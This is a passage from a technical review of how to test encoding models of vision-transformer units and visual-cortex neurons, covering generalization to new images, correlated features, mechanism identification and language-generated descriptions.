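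A report should also include the refitted scale. If it is negative, the model ranks the new images in the wrong order. The full refit needs many images, so a score of 0.3 from 500 new images may be low only because 500 is too few. A model fitted to 500 of the original photographs gives a fair comparison.

In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) fitted models to recordings from area V4, a mid-level visual area in monkeys. They used responses to rendered objects on photographic backgrounds, then tested the models on synthetic patterns. For one network's features, 85% of the recording sites had a correlation above 0.6 on the object images, but only 38% did on the patterns. Refitting the model to the patterns raised its score on them, but the refitted model had almost no success on the object images.

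A refit can succeed on new images even when the model's features are inadequate. Suppose shape and texture have a correlation of 0.9 in photographs and −0.9 in a second set of images. A model that predicts the texture unit from shape alone scores 0.81 on either set when fitted to that set, with a weight of 0.9 on one and −0.9 on the other. When it is fitted to both sets together, its best weight is 0 and it scores 0. The features are adequate only if a single set of weights works for both kinds of image, so after a successful refit the researcher should also fit one model to a mixture of old and new images and test it on held-out images of both kinds.

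Ren and Bashivan also found that the choice of layer affects generalization. Many layers of a ResNet-50 predicted responses to the object images about equally well, but the layer that best predicted responses to the patterns was on average 1.29 layers later than the layer that best predicted responses to the objects. A researcher who picks a layer by its validation score on photographs is therefore choosing among layers with nearly equal scores, and may pick one that transfers badly.

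### Simplified models of artificial networks

No published study appears to have run these splits on encoding models of ViT units. The closest tests on artificial networks use other kinds of simplified model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict the correct closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets. They then simplified the second layer's attention by projecting the vectors that determine it onto the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

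With only four directions, the simplified network almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified network often made different predictions. PCA on the features of an encoding model carries the same risk, because the features of the new images may vary a lot along a direction that PCA discarded.

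A different simplification made each token attend only to the token with the highest attention score. The simplified version matched the original network well except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. On those, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better, which made it a worse description of the original.

An encoding model can go wrong in the same way. The unit described earlier responds to a mug with the word "dog" on it, but a model based on human labels correctly registers no dog and predicts a low response. The model detects dogs better than the unit does, but it mispredicts the unit's response. The score on new images must therefore compare the prediction with the unit's actual response, even when that response seems mistaken.

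Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that depend on one precise feature, such as matching a bracket, and smaller when several local clues supported the same answer. By analogy, an encoding model might transfer worst for a unit that depends on one exact relation between parts of an image, but nobody seems to have tested this.

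*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) uses a short formula in place of the output of a network that analyses data from quantum simulators. In one task, estimating a physical quantity, no formula was simple, accurate on similar data and reliable on new data all at once. One formula put the ferromagnetic cases in nearly the reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Another had a rank correlation of 0.90 but a poor R².

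### Searching for images that the model gets wrong

With an artificial unit, a researcher can search for the images on which the encoding model's predictions are worst, instead of relying on a test set to include them.

The simplest search is to run a million unlabelled photographs through the network and the encoding model, then sort them by the difference y − ŷ. A computer must be able to calculate the encoding model's features, which rules out human labels. Some large errors are expected, since the largest of a million normally distributed errors is typically almost five standard deviations above the mean. What the worst images have in common is more informative. If 40 of the 50 images with the worst underestimates contain printed words, the researcher can collect new photographs with and without words and compare the average errors. The new photographs are necessary because people can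 find a pattern in almost any 50 pictures.

Another search changes the image itself. It starts from a photograph x₀ and follows the gradient to make

[f(x) − ŷ(x)]²

as large as possible while keeping the change ‖x − x₀‖ below a limit. The researcher then checks which of the two numbers has moved. If the prediction rises and the response doesn't, the encoding model relies on something that doesn't affect the unit. If the response rises and the prediction doesn't, the features probably lack something that drives the unit.

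In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) made small targeted changes to images to test encoding models of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The models used features from different networks and predicted held-out responses about equally well. Changes too small for people to notice could push a prediction to the far end of its range, while random noise of the same size had little effect. A change that shifted one model's prediction often failed to shift another's, so models with nearly equal scores relied on different details of the images.

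They did not record brain responses to the altered images. They reasoned that a change nobody can see should hardly affect the brain, so they treated a large change in the prediction as an error. That reasoning fails for a ViT unit, which may itself be very sensitive to invisible changes. If the unit's response changes a lot and the encoding model's prediction barely changes, the encoding model is wrong. The researcher can measure the unit's response, rather than assume it, by running the altered image through the ViT.

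Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded responses to images designed using encoding models. They compared two models of neurons in the face-selective areas of two macaques. One used features from a standard ResNet-50, and the other used features from a version trained adversarially, on images with small changes chosen to mislead it. The two models had nearly identical R² on held-out photographs for many recording sites.

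They then used *feature accentuation*, which edits a photograph step by step to raise or lower an encoding model's prediction. For each model and site, they started from 10 photographs and made 11 versions of each, covering a range of predicted responses. The monkeys saw the images the next day. In the first monkey, the average correlation between the intended and actual responses was 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The standard network's edits mostly changed hair and fur, while the adversarially trained network's edits strengthened the contours of faces.

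These averages come from only five sites per monkey, chosen for their reliable responses. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) describes a larger experiment with similar results, using five macaques and ten networks. Apart from AlexNet, most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but they produced very different edited images. The edits that controlled the neurons consistently came from adversarially trained networks, both convolutional ones and ViTs.

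Prince and colleagues also made images for which one of their two models predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the predictions of the model based on the adversarially trained network correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Such images are useful for comparing two descriptions of an artificial unit. If "dog" and "fur" predict a unit's responses equally well on photographs, a search for images that maximize [ŷ₁(x) − ŷ₂(x)]² should find hairless dogs and fur coats, and the unit's responses to them would show which description predicts better.

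All of this is much faster for a ViT unit than in a monkey experiment, where testing has to wait until the next day. Making and testing 110 edited images takes minutes on a graphics processor. The features must have gradients, so image-text scores and another network's activations work, but human labels don't. If the researcher adds images found by a search to the fitting set, the refitted model needs a new search and a new test.

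### Whether failures on unnatural images matter

A reasonable objection to these tests is that there is no need to predict a unit's responses to images such as furry teapots. A network trained on photographs will mostly process photographs, and training did not directly shape its responses to other images. If an encoding model predicts the unit's responses to photographs well, its failure on spiral gratings may be due more to how unusual the gratings are than to a flaw in the encoding model.

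The objection is partly valid for tests that use noise or abstract patterns. Such images may barely activate a unit in a late layer, and R² can then be very low just because the responses hardly vary. Prediction error measured on the same scale as the responses gives a fairer comparison with photographs.

The objection is much weaker against the other designs. The test images of Madan and colleagues were ordinary photographs, some of them just more saturated than the fitting images, and the scores still fell by a third or more in the cases they reported. People also tend to drop the qualification "in photographs like these" when they use a description such as "responds to dogs". They may want to know how a network will behave on images that may be unlike the fitting set, such as medical scans or a street sign with a sticker on it.

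*The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), a contest to predict brain responses to films, chose its winners solely by their scores on films from outside the training distribution. This makes sense for a contest, where the entries may have similar scores on familiar material. Scoring a model of a single unit this way would discard useful information, because a model that predicts well only on photographs can still be a good model of how the unit responds to photographs.

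The score also depends on the mixture of sketches, noise and edited pictures, and no mixture is neutral, so a single average over all of them means little. The texture swap is a good test of "responds to animal shapes" because it separates shape from texture, the most likely alternative. A low score on white noise hardly counts against the description, because white noise doesn't separate shape from any particular alternative.

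## Why an accurate prediction may not describe the unit

An encoding model can accurately predict a unit's responses without describing the unit. For example, an exact copy of a vision transformer predicts every unit of the original with an R² of 1 on any held-out images, but having the copy doesn't help anyone understand the units. An encoding model may also use features that nobody can name, thousands of features, or the wrong one of two features that usually appear together. Even a short, correct formula for the response doesn't show how the network computes the response or how the response affects the output.

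### Features without names

Encoding models built on another network's activations often score best, but they have the same problem as the copy. If a model puts a large weight on one coordinate of a DINOv2 layer, the researcher still has to find out what that coordinate responds to. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes deep-network models of monkey neurons as the most accurate available but still opaque.

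Neuroscientists still have a good reason to build such models, because they can run far more photographs through a model than they could show a monkey. Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through models of 643 neurons. A researcher who studies a ViT unit can run the same photographs through the ViT itself, so an opaque substitute for the unit has little use.

The substitute can still help find concepts missing from a list of named concepts. If it predicts the unit much better than the list does, the photographs for which only the substitute is accurate may show a missing concept, such as wire fences.

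### Too many terms

Named features do little to describe a unit if the prediction depends on thousands of them. Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated named features with equal weights predict a unit with an R² of 0.42. Each feature then accounts for 0.00042 of the variance, and any ten together account for 0.0042. A second unit might have the same R² but get most of it from three features. The table shows how the score grows with the number of terms for these two invented units.

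| Terms in the model | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², few strong terms | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| R², many weak terms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The full models have equal scores, but only the unit with a few strong terms has a short description. A study should therefore report this curve along with the final score.

To draw it, the researcher chooses the terms for each length using only the fitting and validation images, refits the weights, and scores every length on the same held-out images. If a list contains ten near-synonyms for "grass", ridge regression spreads the weight among them, so deleting nine without refitting would remove most of the predicted grass response. After a refit, the remaining term can reproduce nearly all of that response.

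For the ViT-B/16 neurons that Oikarinen and Weng studied, concepts after the first added little to the average score. A word or two can therefore state most of what their vocabulary can predict about these neurons, although this is a small part of the variance in the neurons' responses.

Some units may have no short description in any vocabulary. Reporting the flat curve is then more honest than presenting the ten highest weights as an explanation. Counting terms also assumes that all terms are about equally easy to understand, but "dog" takes one word, while a measure of how sharply a contour bends compared with its surroundings takes a sentence or two to describe.

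### Features that occur together

A short list of named features can still give credit to the wrong one. Suppose a unit's response is exactly a, a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Another feature, b, has the same mean and variance and a correlation of 0.95 with a across the photographs, but no effect on the unit. With a ridge penalty of 0.1 per image (λ = 1,000 for 10,000 images), the weights satisfy

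1.10 wₐ + 0.95 w_b = 1
0.95 wₐ + 1.10 w_b = 0.95

The fitted weights are wₐ = 0.64 and w_b = 0.31. R² is 0.99 on new photographs of the same kind, so the held-out test does not show that the weights are misleading. Anyone who reads them will conclude that the unit responds to b about half as strongly as to a. On images where a and b are independent, the error is 0.36a − 0.31b, which has a variance of 0.22, and R² falls to 0.78.

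Unlike the model of the earlier texture unit, this model includes the right feature, but the penalty moves part of that feature's weight to the other feature. A penalty of 0.001 per image would give weights of 0.99 and 0.01, but cross-validation usually selects a penalty that small only when the features explain nearly all of the response, which named features rarely do.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that a feature's weight reflects what it contributes given all the others, not how well it predicts alone. In one of their examples, a voxel responds only to faces, but features unrelated to faces get large weights because together they capture the settings in which faces appear. Conversely, a feature that predicts well can get a weight of zero if another feature makes it unnecessary, particularly with the lasso.

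They also describe the *feature fallacy*, which is to treat a model's success as evidence for the particular features in it. For example, the researcher could replace a and b with

s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

Replacing the original features with s and d is a rotation, so ridge regression can reach the same sum of squared errors with the same sum of squared weights. If the researcher doesn't rescale the new features, the model built on s and d makes the same prediction for every image, so no held-out score can show that a is the right feature and s is not. The lasso does distinguish them, because expressing the response takes one weight with a but two with s and d. That is a reason to prefer the shorter description, but it doesn't prove that the network computes a.

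The simplest remedy that Kriegeskorte and Douglas offer is to interpret only the accuracy of whole models and to compare several models. This is safe, but it gives up a lot in interpretability research, which often aims to describe a unit as, for example, "mostly grass, and a little dog". Three approaches keep more of that detail.

One is to measure each feature's *unique variance*, which is the drop in held-out R² when the researcher removes the feature and refits the rest. In the example:

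| Features in the model | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.987 |
| a only | 0.992 |
| b only | 0.895 |

The unique variance of a is 0.987 − 0.895 = 0.092, and that of b is 0.987 − 0.992 = −0.005. Removing b slightly improves the model because ridge regression can no longer give b any of the weight. Unique variance correctly shows that b adds nothing, but it makes a look much less important than it is. The other 0.90 of the score counts as shared between the two features, although the unit doesn't depend on b. If the list also contained an exact duplicate of a, both copies would have a unique variance of about zero. A low value doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, so it is sensible to remove related features in groups as well as one at a time.

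Another check is to refit the model on images resampled with replacement from the fitting set and see how much each weight changes. For example, a different unit's response might be 0.6a plus an unrelated part that makes up 64% of the variance. With 200 fitting images and no penalty, the weight on b has a standard error of 0.18, so it can come out anywhere between about −0.35 and 0.35. The weight would vary too much across refits to be interpreted. With the lasso, the researcher can count how often each feature keeps a nonzero weight. If "grass" is kept in 55 of 100 refits and "lawn" in the other 45, the description should be "grass or lawn".

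Stable weights can still be wrong. In the original example, with 10,000 images, nearly every refit gives weights of about 0.64 and 0.31, because the penalty biases them in the same way each time.

The best check is to change only one feature of an image, as in the earlier swap of a dog's outline. Here, raising b by 1 raises the prediction by 0.31 but leaves the unit's response unchanged. The researcher should repeat the edit on many images, because its effect may depend on what else they contain.

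The hard part is changing one feature without changing others. Turning a lawn brown removes the green and keeps the grass, while replacing it with green carpet does the reverse. But the carpet also changes the texture and perhaps makes the scene look indoors, so it is worth measuring every feature before and after the edit. Sometimes no edit can separate two features. A lawn without grass is hard to imagine, for example, and if "lawn" and "grass" can't be separated in the images of interest, a researcher loses little by merging them.

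### Similar scores from different mechanisms

Even a formula that is correct for every image doesn't determine how the network arrives at the response. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two numbers, p and q. If relu is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, then

max(p, q) = q + relu(p − q) = p + relu(q − p)

One network could use an intermediate unit that is active when p is larger than q, while another uses one that is active when q is larger than p. Both networks give the same output for every input, so comparing their predictions could not distinguish them.

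Explaining some of the variance in responses to new images doesn't show that an encoding model works the way the brain does. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this mistaken inference the *single-model-significance fallacy*. Similarly, a significant linear correlation shows that two variables are related but not that the relation is linear.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested how well prediction scores can identify a mechanism. The benchmark Brain-Score ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. In three of the four areas they examined, networks with very different designs got nearly the same score (standard deviation below 0.03). This could mean that the networks were equally good models of the brain or that the method couldn't distinguish them. To find out which, Han and colleagues replaced the monkey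 recordings with responses from artificial networks whose designs they knew.

The study used six networks: three convolutional ones (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent one with feedback connections (CORnet-S), a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), and MLP-Mixer-B/16, which mixes information between patches without attention. Each network in turn was the target, and the study predicted its units from the features of all six. The source network with the target's architecture had the same training data as the target but different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where source and target were identical.

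The procedure resembled the one used for brains. For each target layer, Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units and recorded their responses to 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They reduced each source layer's activations with a random projection and fitted a ridge regression to each target unit. They used nested cross-validation, with five outer and four inner folds, to choose among five penalties from 0.01 to 100. A source layer's score was the median correlation over the target units, and each source network's score was that of its best layer.

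This test is unusually easy because the responses have no noise and one of the candidates has exactly the right design. The correct network came first for most target layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a network with the wrong design had a higher median score. Most strikingly, CORnet-S predicted some layers of ResNet18 better than a second ResNet18 did. A researcher who trusted the ranking would wrongly conclude that ResNet18 has recurrent connections, as CORnet-S does. The paper reports no case of a wrong design scoring higher for ViT-B/32. In many other layers the correct network won, but its lead over at least one wrong design was not statistically significant.

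The same study also tested centered kernel alignment (CKA), which fits no weights and compares whole layers by how closely their patterns of similarity between images match. CKA ranked the correct network first for every target, although some other networks scored nearly as high.

The results also depended on the images. Han and colleagues compared the score m of the correct network with the average score o of the wrong ones, using the index (m − o)/(m + o). If the correct network scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.14. For every target, the index was lower with pictures of textures and noise than with synthetic objects or photographs, even in early layers, where one might expect textures to work well. Part of this difference may come from sample size, since there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of every other kind. Photographs from the web worked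 at least as well as those from ImageNet, which the targets were trained on.

In their last experiment, Han and colleagues left the target network's exact design out of the candidates, which is more realistic. They used 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers to predict VGG13, ResNet34 and ViT-L/16, and tested only whether the target's own family scored higher. With ridge regression, the families did not differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of ViT-L/16. Scores also varied so much within each family that a researcher who tried only a few networks could easily have picked the wrong family.

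Han and colleagues conclude that the method identifies networks reasonably well under ideal conditions but is unreliable for broad questions, such as whether a network uses convolution or attention. This limitation seems more relevant to brains, where conditions are much worse. They also found that AlexNet predicts the monkey recordings about as well as it predicts another AlexNet, so there may be little left to gain from higher scores.

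Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, followed this up with realistic noise. They fitted 20 vision networks to a set of 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Each network then generated artificial judgments with as much randomness as people's, and they refitted all 20 networks to each set. The network that generated the data should predict new judgments best, but even with millions of training judgments, it did so less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

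The errors favoured some networks over others, so averaging over more experiments wouldn't remove them. Avitan and Golan trace them mainly to the fitted linear weights. These weights change how similar the pictures are to one another within each network, which makes different networks look alike. A less flexible fit predicts people's judgments less well but keeps the networks easier to tell apart. Predicting artificial units avoids the noise in this study but not the problem of flexibility, particularly when ridge regression has thousands of unnamed features to combine.

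One remedy is to give the model information about the mechanism that doesn't come from the responses. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a search for models of a simulated zebrafish whose true connections are known. A model found without structural constraints largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another. When the experimenters disturbed the simulated activity, that model also produced oscillations that the simulation did not. A second model, which was given the connections that exist between the two groups but not their strengths, correctly recovered the sign and the pattern of strengths.

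With a ViT, the researcher also has all the connection strengths. The researcher doesn't need an encoding model to find out whether a ViT uses attention, and can test which attention heads a unit depends on by switching them off one at a time and recording the unit's response. Han and colleagues suggest using images designed to separate mechanisms, such as images that test whether distant parts of a picture interact. For a ViT unit read at the top-left patch, the researcher can change only the bottom-right corner and check whether the unit's value changes. If it does, attention has carried information across the image.

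### What the unit does for the output

An encoding model describes how images affect the unit, not how the unit affects the rest of the network. In a ViT, MLP unit j changes the residual stream at token t by adding

aⱼ(t) · vⱼ

where aⱼ(t) is the unit's value and vⱼ is a vector of outgoing weights. The encoding model predicts aⱼ(t) and contains no information about vⱼ. Two units could have identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing ones. Both would respond to dogs, and the same encoding model would be perfect for both, but one would raise the network's score for the label "dog" while the other lowered it. If both were in the same layer, they would cancel exactly and have no effect on the output.

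Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish between a brain region containing information about a stimulus and representing it. A model that explains variance in the region's activity shows that the information is present. Calling the activity a representation also implies that other regions use the information and that it affects behaviour, which takes a separate experiment to show.

That experiment is easy in an artificial network, as the ablation scores described earlier show. When a researcher removes a unit, it is better to measure how the label scores change than only whether the label changes. Suppose five units each add 2 to the score for "dog", and "dog" beats the next label by 6. Removing any one unit leaves the label unchanged, which might suggest that none matters, but removing all five lowers the score by 10 and changes the label. For the same reason, some experiments should remove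 units in groups.

### The case for prediction

Despite these objections, held-out accuracy is necessary for a full description of a unit, though it isn't sufficient. If a description implies a response of 0.3 and the unit gives 3, the description is wrong or incomplete, or somebody has measured a feature wrongly. The same standard applies to a theory based on reading the weights, because a correct account of the mechanism would also give the correct response.

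A short description of a unit can be useful without predicting everything the unit does. "Responds to dogs" can be true and still explain only 12% of the variance. Reporting the score with the description helps keep readers from assuming that the description is complete.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) defends encoding models because a successful one gives a compact description that researchers can analyse further. This is true of the best cases, though not of a regression on thousands of random projections. Suppose the rule "three for grass, plus one for a dog" predicts a unit's responses to ordinary photographs, dry lawns and drawings of dogs, and also predicts what happens when an edit removes only the grass or only the dog. The rule uses only two named features, and the edits have ruled out the obvious alternatives, so it is reasonable to say that it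 describes the unit. Similarly, "switches the heating on below 18 degrees" describes a thermostat without explaining its wiring, which would need separate evidence.

### Writing the features as a program

More accurate models tend to be harder to interpret. Two studies from 2026 try to make models of the visual cortex both accurate and interpretable, and their methods could also apply to ViT units.

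*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called iWSP, in which a language model writes a program that turns an image into a list of features. The language model is not allowed to train anything, so it has to set every filter by hand or by formula. The program must have fewer than 10,000 features and 100,000 parameters. The feature limit is there because ridge regression might otherwise score well using a huge collection of random features. A fixed script fits the regression to brain responses and returns the correlation, and the language model then revises the program.

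After 600 rounds on brain scans from five people, the best program had 865 lines and produced 9,996 features from 14 kinds of computation. They include Gabor energy, colour contrast, how quickly contours bend, and whether the local shading looks like a pit, a ridge or a bump. Mehta and colleagues then tested these features on four people from a different dataset. The average correlation was 0.443 in early visual areas and 0.317 in higher ones, compared with 0.400 and 0.256 for the best of seven classical models. AlexNet did about as well as the program in early areas and better in higher ones, where its average correlation was 0.391.

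To check that the program is readable, the researchers had a language model summarize it in 185 words. They gave only the summary and the task to four fresh sessions, which wrote new programs. On the original dataset, the new programs averaged 0.451, compared with 0.488 for the original and 0.430 for a standard Gabor model, so the summary preserved 37% of the improvement over the Gabor model. The new programs' predictions were also closer to the original's than those of an AlexNet layer with similar accuracy, which suggests that the summary conveyed something specific to the program.

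The 185-word summary describes the features the model measures in a picture, but not what any one voxel responds to. Each voxel still has 9,996 weights, which the script refitted for every new program. A summary like this would have the same limitation for a ViT unit, and the researcher would still need to plot the score against the number of terms.

Correlated features are a problem here too. Mehta and colleagues first divided the correlation in each brain area among the 14 computations, according to how strongly each one's part of the prediction varied with the measured response. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, average local shading got 38% of the credit and average Gabor energy about 10%. They then removed each computation in turn and refitted the model, which reversed the order of the two. The squared correlation fell by only 1.5% of its value without shading and 2.0% without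 Gabor energy, and 96% of it was not unique to any computation. The 38% therefore does not show that V1 mainly computes shading.

The best argument for readable features comes from a different experiment in the same paper, in which a person listened to stories in a scanner. The language model had been slowly improving its features when the average correlation jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 in one step, well above the 0.079 reached with GPT-2 XL features. The new features encoded only how far into the story each word came. Brain responses in this dataset start high and end low in every scan, whatever the story is about, so the features were predicting the responses from the time elapsed in the scan.

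Testing on held-out stories didn't reveal the error, because the same drift appears in them. Mehta and colleagues found the error by reading the program. An opaque model could have gained just as much from the drift, and its higher score would have looked like progress in understanding language.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their programs combine textbook ideas and have few layers, which may be why the programs do worse in higher visual areas. They also did no experiments that intervene in the brain, so they can't say which of the programs' computations the brain uses. For a ViT unit, researchers could test this directly by editing images and changing the network's internal values. Mehta and colleagues suggest using their method to approximate black-box networks but have not yet tried it.

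### Checking descriptions in words

Lad and colleagues start from an opaque model and try to describe its behaviour in words. They studied 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in macaque V4. Each neuron had a *digital twin*, an encoding model based on a convolutional network and fitted to recordings from the animal. They used the twin to select the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest predicted responses and, for neurons active enough to be suppressed, the 15 with the lowest. A language model wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, then used the captions to describe what excites the neuron and what suppresses it. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye.

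To test a description, Lad and colleagues had an image generator draw new pictures from it and used the twin to predict the neuron's response to them. The descriptions specified what should appear better than they specified its position, size or angle, so the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. They did the same with random photographs for comparison. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which at least one picture passed the threshold, measured against responses to natural images.

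| Neurons and test | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the columns is good evidence that the descriptions contain specific information about the neurons, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because only the best picture for each neuron counts. As with other tests limited to strong responses, a description that is too broad can pass this test. The test also doesn't measure how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs that fit the description, so these percentages are a poor guide to the simulation scores the descriptions would get.

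The responses are also the twin's predictions, not new recordings, so a description might reflect the twin's mistakes. Lad and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping only neurons whose twin had a held-out correlation above 0.4. This excluded nearly half of the V4 neurons, and the remaining ones may be easier to describe. Lad and colleagues note that the captioning model, the image generator and the twins may all work best on pictures like those in ImageNet.

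They offer two possible reasons for the low figure for suppression in V1. Many different kinds of picture may fail to activate a V1 neuron, so a single description can't cover them all. Or words may be too coarse for properties such as an exact angle or stripe width. If so, a formula would probably work better than a sentence for units in early ViT blocks. A formula such as "Gabor energy at 35 degrees, 12 cycles across the image" still names a feature, even though an image generator may be unable to draw it on request.

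A researcher studying a ViT unit does not need a digital twin to predict its responses, because the researcher can record the unit's actual response to every generated picture. The researcher can also score the description on a large random sample of photographs, which would show whether the description is too broad.
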